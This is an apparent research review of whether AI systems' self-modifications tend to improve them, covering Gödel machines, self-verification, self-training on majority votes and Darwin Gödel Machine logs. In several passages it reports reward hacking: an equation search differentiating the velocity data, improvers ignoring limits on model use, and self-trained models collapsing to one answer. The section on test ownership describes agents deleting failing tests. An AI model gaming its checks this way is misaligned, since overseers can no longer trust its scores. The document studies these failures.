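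Suwandi and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see what the model relied on. Without the observed data and the kernels' scores, results were significantly worse, so the model's general knowledge of kernels was not enough. Without instructions on how to combine kernels, only 68% of its proposals were valid, compared with 100% in the other versions. Some of the model's apparent skill at proposing changes therefore came from the people who wrote its instructions.

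*EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with a standard random operator as the editor in a system that searches for equations. Llama-3.1-8B, another small language model, proposes the form of an equation, and a separate program fits the constants. The random operator replaces a randomly chosen part of the equation with a randomly generated one. Rossetti and colleagues ran each version five times on two sets of data from simulated oscillators. The language model's equations were more accurate, both within the range of the training data and outside it.

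This experiment also used selection. Each round produced ten new equations, which competed with the ten existing ones on accuracy and simplicity, and the search lasted for 100 rounds. The experiment shows that the language model gave the selection process better equations to choose from, but not whether its average edit improved an equation. The language model's prompt also stated that the data came from a damped oscillator with a driving force and identified the position and velocity variables, information the random operator had no way to use.

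Knowledge of this kind can also help a system raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. An older language-model system called LLM-SR had to express acceleration in terms of quantities such as position and velocity. In six of 20 runs on one of the oscillators, it returned an expression that numerically differentiates the velocity data. This expression is extremely accurate, because acceleration is by definition the rate of change of velocity, but it reveals nothing about the forces involved. A random operator that can only combine ordinary mathematical functions could not have found it.

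One older comparison did leave selection out. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) sampled edits to existing software at random, some from a language model and some from standard operators that insert or rearrange statements. With the two more detailed prompts, 292 and 230 of the model's edits passed all the software's tests, compared with 166 and 91 for the two standard operators. The standard operators produced more edits that were syntactically valid, and over 50% more distinct ones. Passing the tests shows only that an edit did no detectable harm, and whether it made the software better is a separate matter. (*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) also accepts every valid change from both kinds of editor, but it studies whether repeated edits converge.)

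### Edits that do nothing

A self-modifying system can do better than random mutation by hardly changing anything. Rewording comments in its code, for example, does less harm than random edits but doesn't improve the system.

Many edits by language models have been of this sort. In *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement*, Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for code edits and ran it on 3,232 edits that three language models had proposed for five software projects. It put 2,711 of them (84%) in the category "No change", and in roughly 37% of those, the model's answer contained no code. Among the categories of edits that probably do affect behaviour, the share that compiled ranged from 17% to 100%.

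The 84% figure is uncertain because the classifier agreed with human labels on only 66% of a separate sample of 218 edits. The human labels are probably a better guide, and 129 of them (59%) were "No change". The language models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the proportion of empty edits may well be far lower today. Still, these results are a reason to count how often an editor changes anything before crediting it with doing no harm.

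Edits that do nothing pull an editor's average effect towards zero. If 60% of edits do nothing and the rest raise the score by 2 points on average, the overall bias is only +0.8 points.

### The no-free-lunch objection

A more general objection is that no editor can be better than chance at everything. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved in their "no free lunch" theorems that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

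Over all possible assignments of scores to programs, one program's score carries no information about another's. For example, suppose there are four possible programs and each scores either 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible assignments. If the parent scores 0, eight assignments remain, and each of the other three programs scores 1 in four of them. Any child the editor proposes is therefore better than the parent in half of the remaining assignments, however carefully the editor has studied the parent.

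The usual reply is that real problems are a tiny and unusual subset of all possible ones. In most of the assignments the theorems average over, scores follow no pattern, so fixing a bug is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Real software does have patterns. Similar programs often behave similarly, a method that sorts one list correctly will sort another, and the same physical laws apply to many different machines. An editor that has learned these patterns can beat chance on problems that have them. It therefore does worse than chance on some problems that don't, but those may never come up.

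This reply seems right. The theorems rule out a purely general argument for a bias toward improvement, but real AI systems could still have one. Anyone who expects an editor's changes to be good has to claim that the regularities it has learned also hold for the system it is editing. That claim is easier to defend for an ordinary web application than for an AI system with an untried design.

Rossetti and colleagues provide some evidence that learned regularities extend a little beyond familiar cases. They tested their system on 129 equations that other researchers had made by adding invented terms to known scientific formulas, so that a model could not recall the answer. On the physics problems, the typical error of its equations outside the range of the training data was about 0.00005 as a share of the variation in the data, compared with 0.04 for the best system without a language model.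 These are comparisons of whole systems, so the editor may account for only part of the difference. Although the equations predicted well, they usually bore little structural resemblance to the true ones.

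## Can a system's own judgement replace external selection?

A system that drafts mostly bad changes to itself can still submit mostly good ones if it can recognize the bad drafts. How well this works depends on how well the system judges its own work. The strictest standard it could apply is to require proof that a change is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment, and a utility function. This function scores how well things go over the rest of the machine's lifetime, taking into account the resources its computations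 use.

The proof searcher runs many short programs, each of which writes a candidate rewrite and a chain of deductions about it. It looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite at a certain time will give higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Once it finds such a proof, the machine switches to the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps searching, and it might find a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite available now is worth 5 points but would prevent a later one worth 20 that the search is expected to find. The machine can't prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, relative to its axioms and initial search method.

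A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. If its axioms are true, its changes are biased toward improvement even without an outside test. Individual rewrites can still turn out badly, because the proofs concern only expected utility. If the axioms misdescribe the world, the proofs are little evidence that a rewrite is an improvement.

The main practical difficulty is how long the search can take. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the available time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, it gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10²⁶ steps, or three billion years at a billion steps per second.

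Modern AI systems can find proofs far faster than this blind search, but they would still need the axioms. To prove that a new instruction will make a coding agent more accurate, the machine would need axioms about what tasks users will bring and how a network with billions of weights will respond to them, and nobody knows how to write these down. Even with such axioms, the machine would have to ignore improvements whose value it couldn't prove, however large, because Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

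Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep the name but replace proofs with benchmark tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it will later improve itself. The original machine's proofs also cover those later improvements.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it tries to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. *Tiling Agents*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, describes such a machine as "tiling" itself. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to building this successor.

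The parent can't check each of the child's future actions in advance, since the reason to build the child is that it will think of things the parent hasn't. More generally, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out, an agent that is part of the world has to rely on models that fit inside that world. The parent therefore needs a general argument:

1. The child acts only when the axioms prove that the action is safe.
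2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore, the child's actions are safe.

The second step fails. According to Löb's theorem, if a system of axioms proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. A system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it already proves that statement. If it could do this for every statement, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and therefore that 0 = 1, which would make it useless.

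A system can often prove that a successor's axioms are sound if they are weaker than its own. But that successor can then do the same only for a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

The obstacle seems to affect even a case that Schmidhuber considers easy. He suggests that a Gödel machine could readily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the small amount of resources required. But finding rewrites faster helps only if the rewrites are good, and to show this the machine again has to trust its own axioms.

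Researchers have tried several ways round the obstacle. "Parametric polymorphism", which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed themselves, attaches a countdown to each guarantee of safety. The child's countdown is one lower than the parent's, but the axioms never fix the starting number, so both can use the same axioms. Other approaches replace proof with probability, since a system that is never fully certain can trust its own judgement almost completely without contradiction. *Logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time, can learn to trust their own later estimates in this way. A third approach uses paraconsistent logic, in which a single contradiction doesn't make every statement provable.

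Designers can also keep the proof checker outside the part of the system that can change. People then have to trust one checker instead of relying on each generation's judgement of the next. But this is external selection, with the proof checker as the test.

The obstacle prevents a system from proving that its own reasoning is sound, but it doesn't imply that the system's changes will be bad. Engineers can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and they still build better tools. Today's systems don't rely on proofs, so how often their judgement is right matters more than whether they can prove it sound.

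### The gap between generating and checking

Suppose 30% of a system's proposals are right, and its checker accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 24 right ones and 28 wrong ones. The checker has therefore raised the share of right proposals from 30% to about 46% without outside help.

If the checker instead accepts 60% of both kinds, it passes 18 right proposals and 42 wrong ones, so the share of right proposals is still 30%. The gain depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. In the first case the ratio is 2, which raises the odds that a proposal is right from 3:7 to 6:7. When the rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and there is no gain, however strict or lenient the checker is.

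A useful checker may still not produce a bias toward improvement. If each right proposal adds one point to the score and each wrong one subtracts one, the average change is −0.4 before checking and about −0.08 after it. The average stays negative, which is worse than changing nothing, unless the checker accepts fewer than about 34% of the wrong proposals.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gain from checking as the *generation-verification gap*:

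gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average score. Reweighting means giving more weight to the answers g rates highly, for example by discarding the rest. In the example above, the gap is 16 points. Dividing this by the room for improvement, 70 points, gives a *relative gap* of 23%.

Song and colleagues measured the gap when a model checks itself by drawing 128 answers to each question and having the same model rate them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from almost any method of checking. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. In a separate experiment that varied the generator and the checker independently, better checkers widened the gap, but better generators narrowed it because they made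 errors that were harder to spot. A self-improving system that gets better at producing changes therefore also has to get better at judging them to keep the gap from narrowing.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for all four sizes of the Qwen-2 model. A model that doesn't know who won a race is unlikely to recognize the winner's name. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 9%, and checking raised this by 17 points. The three smaller models gained almost nothing, although checking a finished grid takes only a few simple rules.

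Song and colleagues also trained each model on the answers it had accepted, then repeated the process. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of every size. The answers also became less varied, so a model was less likely to find a right answer in many attempts. The variety probably fell because the models rejected correct but unusual answers.

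Combining checking methods helps if they make different mistakes. With the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods each produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three produced a gap of 3.7 points.

These experiments concern answers to questions. Edits can be easier to judge than answers because a system can run an edited program, which makes many errors obvious. But an edit to an agent affects every task the agent will attempt, so its average effect can be harder to judge than a single answer.

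### Sharpening

A model that trains on its own output receives no new facts about the world. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) suggests that this training could still help because models contain knowledge that they can't easily use. A model may be able to recognize a good response that it rarely produces.

They define a *self-reward*, r(y | x), as a score for response y to prompt x that depends on nothing outside the model. *Sharpening* is any process that shifts the model toward responses with higher self-rewards. A fully sharpened model always gives the response

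argmax r(y | x)

which is the response that scores highest. The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

A model writes one word at a time, so it may not produce its most probable response. Suppose it gives the first word "Add" a probability of 0.6 and "Divide" a probability of 0.4. After "Add", no continuation has a probability above 0.3, while after "Divide", one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Choosing the most probable word at each step leads to a response with a probability of at most 0.18, although the best response starting with "Divide" has a probability of 0.36. Finding the most probable response can require an enormous search, even though scoring a complete response is easy.

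Audrey Huang and colleagues approximated that search by drawing 50 complete responses and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than choosing the most likely word at each step. They then trained some of the models on the chosen responses, which also improved performance. A model trained this way can give a better response on its first attempt.

Similarly, sharpening could help an editor that has a good idea once in 50 drafts to propose it straight away, but only if it rates that idea above the other 49. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time and four others 15% of the time each, and it rates the most frequent answer highest. Sharpening raises its accuracy from 40% to 100% if the most frequent answer is right, but lowers it from 15% to zero if one of the others is right.

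### Reviewing one's own answers

A model can also reread its answer and revise it. Early papers reported large gains from this, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains depended on using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. This meant that the model in the earlier experiments never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without this help and obtained the following accuracies, in percent.

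| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without help | Reviews stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The model wrote the revisions in both cases, and only the rule for keeping them differed. Some of the gain in the last column is luck, because a model that gets another try after every wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes guess correctly.

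High accuracy makes unaided review harder. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. On review, it flags every wrong answer and 5% of the right ones, then replaces all the flagged answers, and half of the replacements are right. Out of 100 answers, it repairs 2.5 and spoils about 2.4 on average, so it gains almost nothing even though it catches every error.

Today's reasoning models, which are newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write out long chains of thought in which they often recheck a step and change course before answering. Much of this skill comes from reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The rewards usually depend on known answers or on whether code runs correctly, so the judgement a model uses to check its own work was largely learned from external tests.

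Recent papers still report problems when models review finished answers without help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-critique as brittle and useful mostly for large models that already reason well. *AhaPro* (2026), in a review of earlier work, notes that models correct their reasoning better when they are told where the error is, which suggests that finding the error is a large part of the difficulty. The evidence on small models may be a poor guide to the strongest ones, since Song and colleagues found that checking improves with scale.

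### Training on one's own votes

Jie Huang's team also compared two ways of combining nine responses from the same model. When copies of the model debated the answer, they were right 83.0% of the time, but a majority vote was right 88.2% of the time. Choosing the most common answer can therefore work better than having copies of a model criticise each other's answers, and several groups have used agreement between responses to train models without using known correct answers.

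In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the attempts that matched it. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on one, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. The model trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, but training on one benchmark also improved its performance on others.

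After training, the model's single answers could be more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which is surprising if the model only learns to copy the vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by how training on some questions changes the answers to others. Each training step adds up adjustments from a batch of questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. If the wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the right votes reinforce one another. Methods that the model learns from questions it gets right can then correct its answers to others. The model's majority vote was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems outside the training set. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66.

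The explanation depends on the errors being unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected direction of the training step stayed the same. When they reversed 20% based on response length, the step's similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical. At 31%, the similarity was slightly negative, so training would have made the model worse. A judge that makes many random mistakes can therefore be safer than one that makes fewer mistakes, all biased in the same direction.

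Even when errors were unrelated, training on votes helped less than training on correct answers. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, training on votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

Longer self-training often reduces accuracy. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes with three sets of problems. Early gains matched those from training on correct answers, and the model's best score was about twice its score before training. But on the hardest set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers continued to help. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned a perfect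 reward because all its attempts agreed.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a mathematical account of the process. If the model fully adapts to each round of rewards on a single question, then

new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the multiplier is 2, an answer that starts with a 40% share rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. Real training steps are smaller, but the share still approaches 100% as long as the same answer stays in the majority. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right.

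He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On a large set of problems, they tried five rewards based on confidence or agreement and adjusted the training settings to keep each one stable. Even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer did not lead to collapse, which may explain why Zuo and colleagues saw steady gains on small benchmarks.

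Other groups have found similar failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model failed under prolonged training on votes or confidence except one specialized in mathematics, which avoided failure only when trained on votes. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), every method that trained without correct answers eventually collapsed, and Llama3.1-8B got worse from the start.

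Taking more votes removes the error from a small sample, but if a model prefers the wrong answer, even a thousand votes will select it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias as generally "unidentifiable without external supervision".

Shafayat and colleagues' most direct remedy was to restore a little external supervision. They set aside 1% of the problems, with correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked, which preserved the improvement the model had made using its own judgement.

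### Who can change the test

Coding agents usually run tests on their own work. He et al. regard program execution and proof checking as external rewards, and argue that these scale better than rewards based on confidence or votes because a compiler's checks don't become less reliable as the model improves. This is true of the compiler, but a person or the system must also decide what to compile, what result to expect, and what to do after a failure. If the system makes those decisions, the selection is at least partly internal.

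Suppose people write a set of tests, the agent can't edit them, and a change that fails can't go into use. Selection is then external, even if the agent starts the tests and reads the results. If the agent can delete a failing test or install the change anyway, selection is internal, even if people wrote every test. (Tampering of this kind is mainly a safety problem.)

Tests that an agent writes itself are useful but limited. If the agent misreads a request to sort a list from largest to smallest, it may write a program that sorts from smallest to largest and a test that checks for that order. The test would then pass even though the program is wrong. It would probably still catch a crash or a typing error.

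Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 changes are right, 40 contain slips that its tests catch, and 30 rest on misunderstandings that are also built into its tests. If the agent accepts every change that passes, 30 of the 60 accepted changes are right. More tests based on the same misunderstandings can't raise this share, but one good test written by someone who understood the request could. These misunderstandings resemble the related errors in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, which don't cancel out however many there are.

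An earlier version of the same model can serve as a judge outside the system's control. Shafayat and colleagues also took a majority vote from the model before training and kept those answers fixed. Training on them was much more stable than training on fresh votes, and reached similar accuracy. The original model is no better a judge than the trained one, but the trained model can't raise its reward by changing the fixed answers.

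A fixed judge becomes outdated. Wilson and colleagues found that, later in training, votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provided much less of the useful training signal. A self-modifying system's tests also become outdated, because they eventually become too easy or stop matching its work. For the tests to remain external, someone other than the system has to update them.

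## What do the records of self-modifying coding agents show?

Most teams that build self-modifying agents report the score of their best agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine team also released logs of the changes its agents attempted, including those that broke the agent, so other researchers can check how good the changes were before selection.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from one simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 whose weights stayed fixed. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds, each of which attempted one new agent:

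1. A program draws a parent at random from an archive of earlier agents. Each agent's weight in the draw is σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where s is its score, c is the number of working children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.
2. The program picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random, or sometimes a general goal that the designers wrote.
3. For a failed task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads the log of the attempt and the results of tests that the agent never saw. It then proposes one improvement, which should help with coding in general and not only with that task.
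4. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, without seeing the failure.
5. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts about 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents attempt another 140.

Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score, so selection works mainly through the choice of parents. An agent that scores 50% and has no children is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as a childless agent that scores 20%, but it loses that advantage once it has nine working children.

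The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful edits included a tool for viewing and replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

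Some of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, beating the original agent by little more than one percentage point with either of two Claude models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the original agent scored 14%.

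| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

They concluded that the system needs both self-editing and the archive. The last row also bears on the quality of the edits, because without an archive each child becomes the next parent regardless of its score, and almost all of the improvement disappears.

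### Whether the edits repaired the failures behind them

He applied the randomized test for directedness to these logs. Of 145 eligible edits across six runs, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them (the target), compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for targets and 11.6% for other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). The e-value was 0.15, far below the threshold of 20.

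The test could have missed a small effect, since it had a 72% chance of detecting a 6-point advantage for targets. It had a 96% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage, which would have roughly doubled the repair rate. The edits were also no better aimed at the target's programming language or code repository.

One explanation is that o1 had instructions to propose general improvements. Early in the main SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures from two repositories with the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines. The agent had to rewrite whole files, so this was a sensible idea, and o1 might have suggested it after reading almost any log.

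The designers' goals had a clearer effect. One was to stop the agent from submitting empty answers. All eight working children with this goal submitted fewer of them, and the average rate fell by 10.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for children of other edits. Another was to stop the agent from running out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Every working child with this goal also improved on that problem, but only 18% of attempts produced a child that worked well enough to reach the second round of testing, compared with 40% for other edits. Neither goal improved overall performance much. Edits with a designer's goal raised the score by 0.34 points on average, and edits based on o1's diagnoses raised it by 0.33.

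### The average effect of an edit

On SWE-bench, the average change in score from parent to working child was +1.1 points in the full system (39 children, standard error about 1.2), −0.7 with the original agent as editor (24 children, standard error about 1.4) and +0.1 without an archive (25 children, standard error about 0.7). None of these averages is distinguishable from zero, though an average gain of 2 or 3 points in the full system would also fit the data.

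The edits had effects even though their average effect was near zero. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit in the full system fixed about 7 and broke about 6. Some of these changes are noise, but by He's estimate the real effects of edits also varied widely. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, by Li, Li and Li (2026), highlights two agents from the original experiments that were both meant to add finer-grained file editing. One scored 23.3% and the other scored 40.5%. A good idea for an edit can therefore succeed or fail depending on how the agent implements it.

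The edits did not get better as the agents improved. In the full system, higher-scoring parents did not produce larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. One would expect this if early edits fix the easiest problems, or if a good agent's score has further to fall.

These averages all exclude children that didn't work. About half of the attempts in the full system produced an agent that could no longer edit code, and so couldn't solve coding tasks. If we count these broken children as scoring zero, an attempt by a parent that scores 30% lowers the score by about 15 points on average. An agent that installed its edits without checking that the result runs would soon break itself. But an agent could easily do this check without outside help, so the average among working children is more useful.

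### The run in which every working child replaced its parent

The SWE-bench run without an archive comes closest to a direct test of unselected edits. Scores did not affect which agent became the next parent, and the only selection was removing children that couldn't edit code. The first agent scored 20%, and no agent scored higher than 23.3% in 80 rounds.

About 25 of the 80 attempts produced a working child. If each working edit had added exactly half a point, the last agent would have scored about 32%. Edits vary, however, and a few bad ones could have hidden a positive average. He simulated the run many times with different average gains and calculated how often the highest score would stay at or below 23.3%:

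- If every edit has the same effect, this happens less than 5% of the time once the average gain exceeds about 0.1 points. The limit is so low because noise alone would typically push the highest of 25 measured scores to about 24%.
- If the real effects of edits have a standard deviation of 2 points, the limit rises to about 0.45 points. The total effect of 25 such edits has a standard deviation of 10 points, so an unlucky run can cancel a fairly large expected gain.

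The run is therefore hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about half a point per working edit, but it is compatible with a smaller gain, no gain or a small loss. The limit would be looser if the edits varied more than this, but the measured effects in this run had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, including noise.

This is also a single run, and its agents never became much better than the first one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bad edit makes later improvements harder when the system can't return to an earlier agent. We therefore can't infer from this run what a stronger agent would do if it kept all its working edits.

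### How selection could have produced the gain

Selection can raise scores even when edits have no effect on average. To test whether this could explain the full system's 30-point gain, He simulated edits with an average effect of zero. The simulation used the real system's rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive, and used the logs to set the share of working children, the noise and the spread of the edits' effects.

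| SWE-bench run | Median highest score in 2,000 simulations | Range covering 90% of simulations | Actual highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

In the simulated full system, an agent that happens to gain 6 points is more likely to become a parent. Its children start from the higher score, and some of them gain again. The children that lose points stay in the archive but rarely become parents.

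These results show that selection among edits with no average benefit could explain the gain, but they do not establish that it did. The ranges are wide enough that edits with a small positive average would probably fit as well, and the measured average in the full system was +1.1. The match for the run without an archive is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation assumes that edits in that run had no real effect, so the simulated scores could hardly have changed.

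### The advantage of self-editing

One result in the logs clearly favours self-editing. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. (Zhang and colleagues report 51.3% and 32.5%.) The difference was much larger on Polyglot, at 75% compared with 23%.

On SWE-bench, the gap between self-editing agents and the original agent appeared in the second half of the runs. In the first half, the two succeeded about equally often, at 43% and 42%. In the second half, self-editing agents succeeded 55% of the time and the original agent 23%. The original agent became worse at editing the other agents as they changed, while the improved agents could still edit themselves.

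The higher success rate probably came from improvements that selection had preserved, such as safer tools for editing files. Self-editing alone doesn't explain it, because agents in the run without an archive also edited themselves, and only 32.5% of those attempts worked. Those agents stayed close to the original in ability.

A higher success rate leaves more candidates to select from, even if the average working edit is no better. It is less clear how much this raised the final scores, because the 11-point gap between the full system and the fixed editor on SWE-bench comes from one run of each, and the ranges in the simulations overlap heavily. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the gap on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the version with a fixed editor reached 28%.

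All of this evidence comes from one system with two models from 2024. The developers tested each agent only once, and most of the Polyglot agents attempted just 10 tasks. The analysis also relied on logs that other people had collected for a different purpose, so the number of usable edits was small.

### A stronger and a weaker editor in the same loop

An earlier experiment shows how much the editor's own ability can matter. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring function, gets several new versions of the code from a language model, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each improver by the average quality of its solutions to a test problem that involved finding a hidden pattern in noisy strings of bits.

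With GPT-4, the improver's average performance across five runs rose over one to three rounds. Without further changes, the improved version also outperformed the original on five other problems. On one of them, a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the score rose from 21% to 75%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. Performance improved by 3% or more in only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5.

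Every model started with the same selection rule, so the difference must come largely from the edits the models proposed. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One kind of edit, which replaced random pieces of text in a program, did little harm to the short solutions used to test the improver but ruined longer programs such as the improver itself. When most proposals were harmful, selection sometimes favoured an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, which ended further progress. Mixtral's performance fell more slowly because many of its edits only reworded prompts or improved documentation.

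Selection also sometimes rewarded the wrong things. Improvers that ignored limits on language model use scored higher, so the process kept them when nothing enforced the limits. In another case, a bug in the scoring code allowed an "accuracy" above 1,000%.

Since the improver returned only its best candidate, even the successful GPT-4 runs don't show that GPT-4's average proposal was an improvement.

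### Systems that change how parents are chosen

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that its agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Its agents edit their whole codebase. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far becomes the next editor after each round of testing. This is similar to the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always chose the best agent as the parent.

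The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates a parent by the results of its whole family, which includes the parent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40% but its descendants average 35%, while agent B scores 30% and its descendants average 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A if both had the same number of children, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. It estimates a range of plausible success rates for each family, draws one value from each range, and picks the family with the highest draw. Families with few results have wide ranges, so they are still sometimes picked.

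The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench Verified, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). It used different language models from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the benefit of the new rule. *HGM-Dual* (2026) keeps the rule but gives the editor a summary of the edits in the parent's lineage and what happened after each one.

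The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set that procedure and the system couldn't change it. The experiments compare the new system with a version whose proposal procedure can't change and with a version in which each new agent automatically becomes the next parent. The second comparison is more useful for measuring bias because it removes selection by score without altering how the system modifies itself.

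### Seven accepted changes out of 99

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more information about rejected changes. Its system, AIDE², improves the scaffold of an agent that does AI research tasks such as training a model or speeding up an algorithm. Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model than those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, writes the changes, and the agents run on Gemini 3 Flash during testing. AIDE² keeps a change only if the new agent beats the best agent so far on hidden data.

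In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted 7 of 99 proposed changes, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other runs accepted two and four changes. AIDE²'s acceptance rates are not directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's because the two systems have very different conditions for keeping a change.

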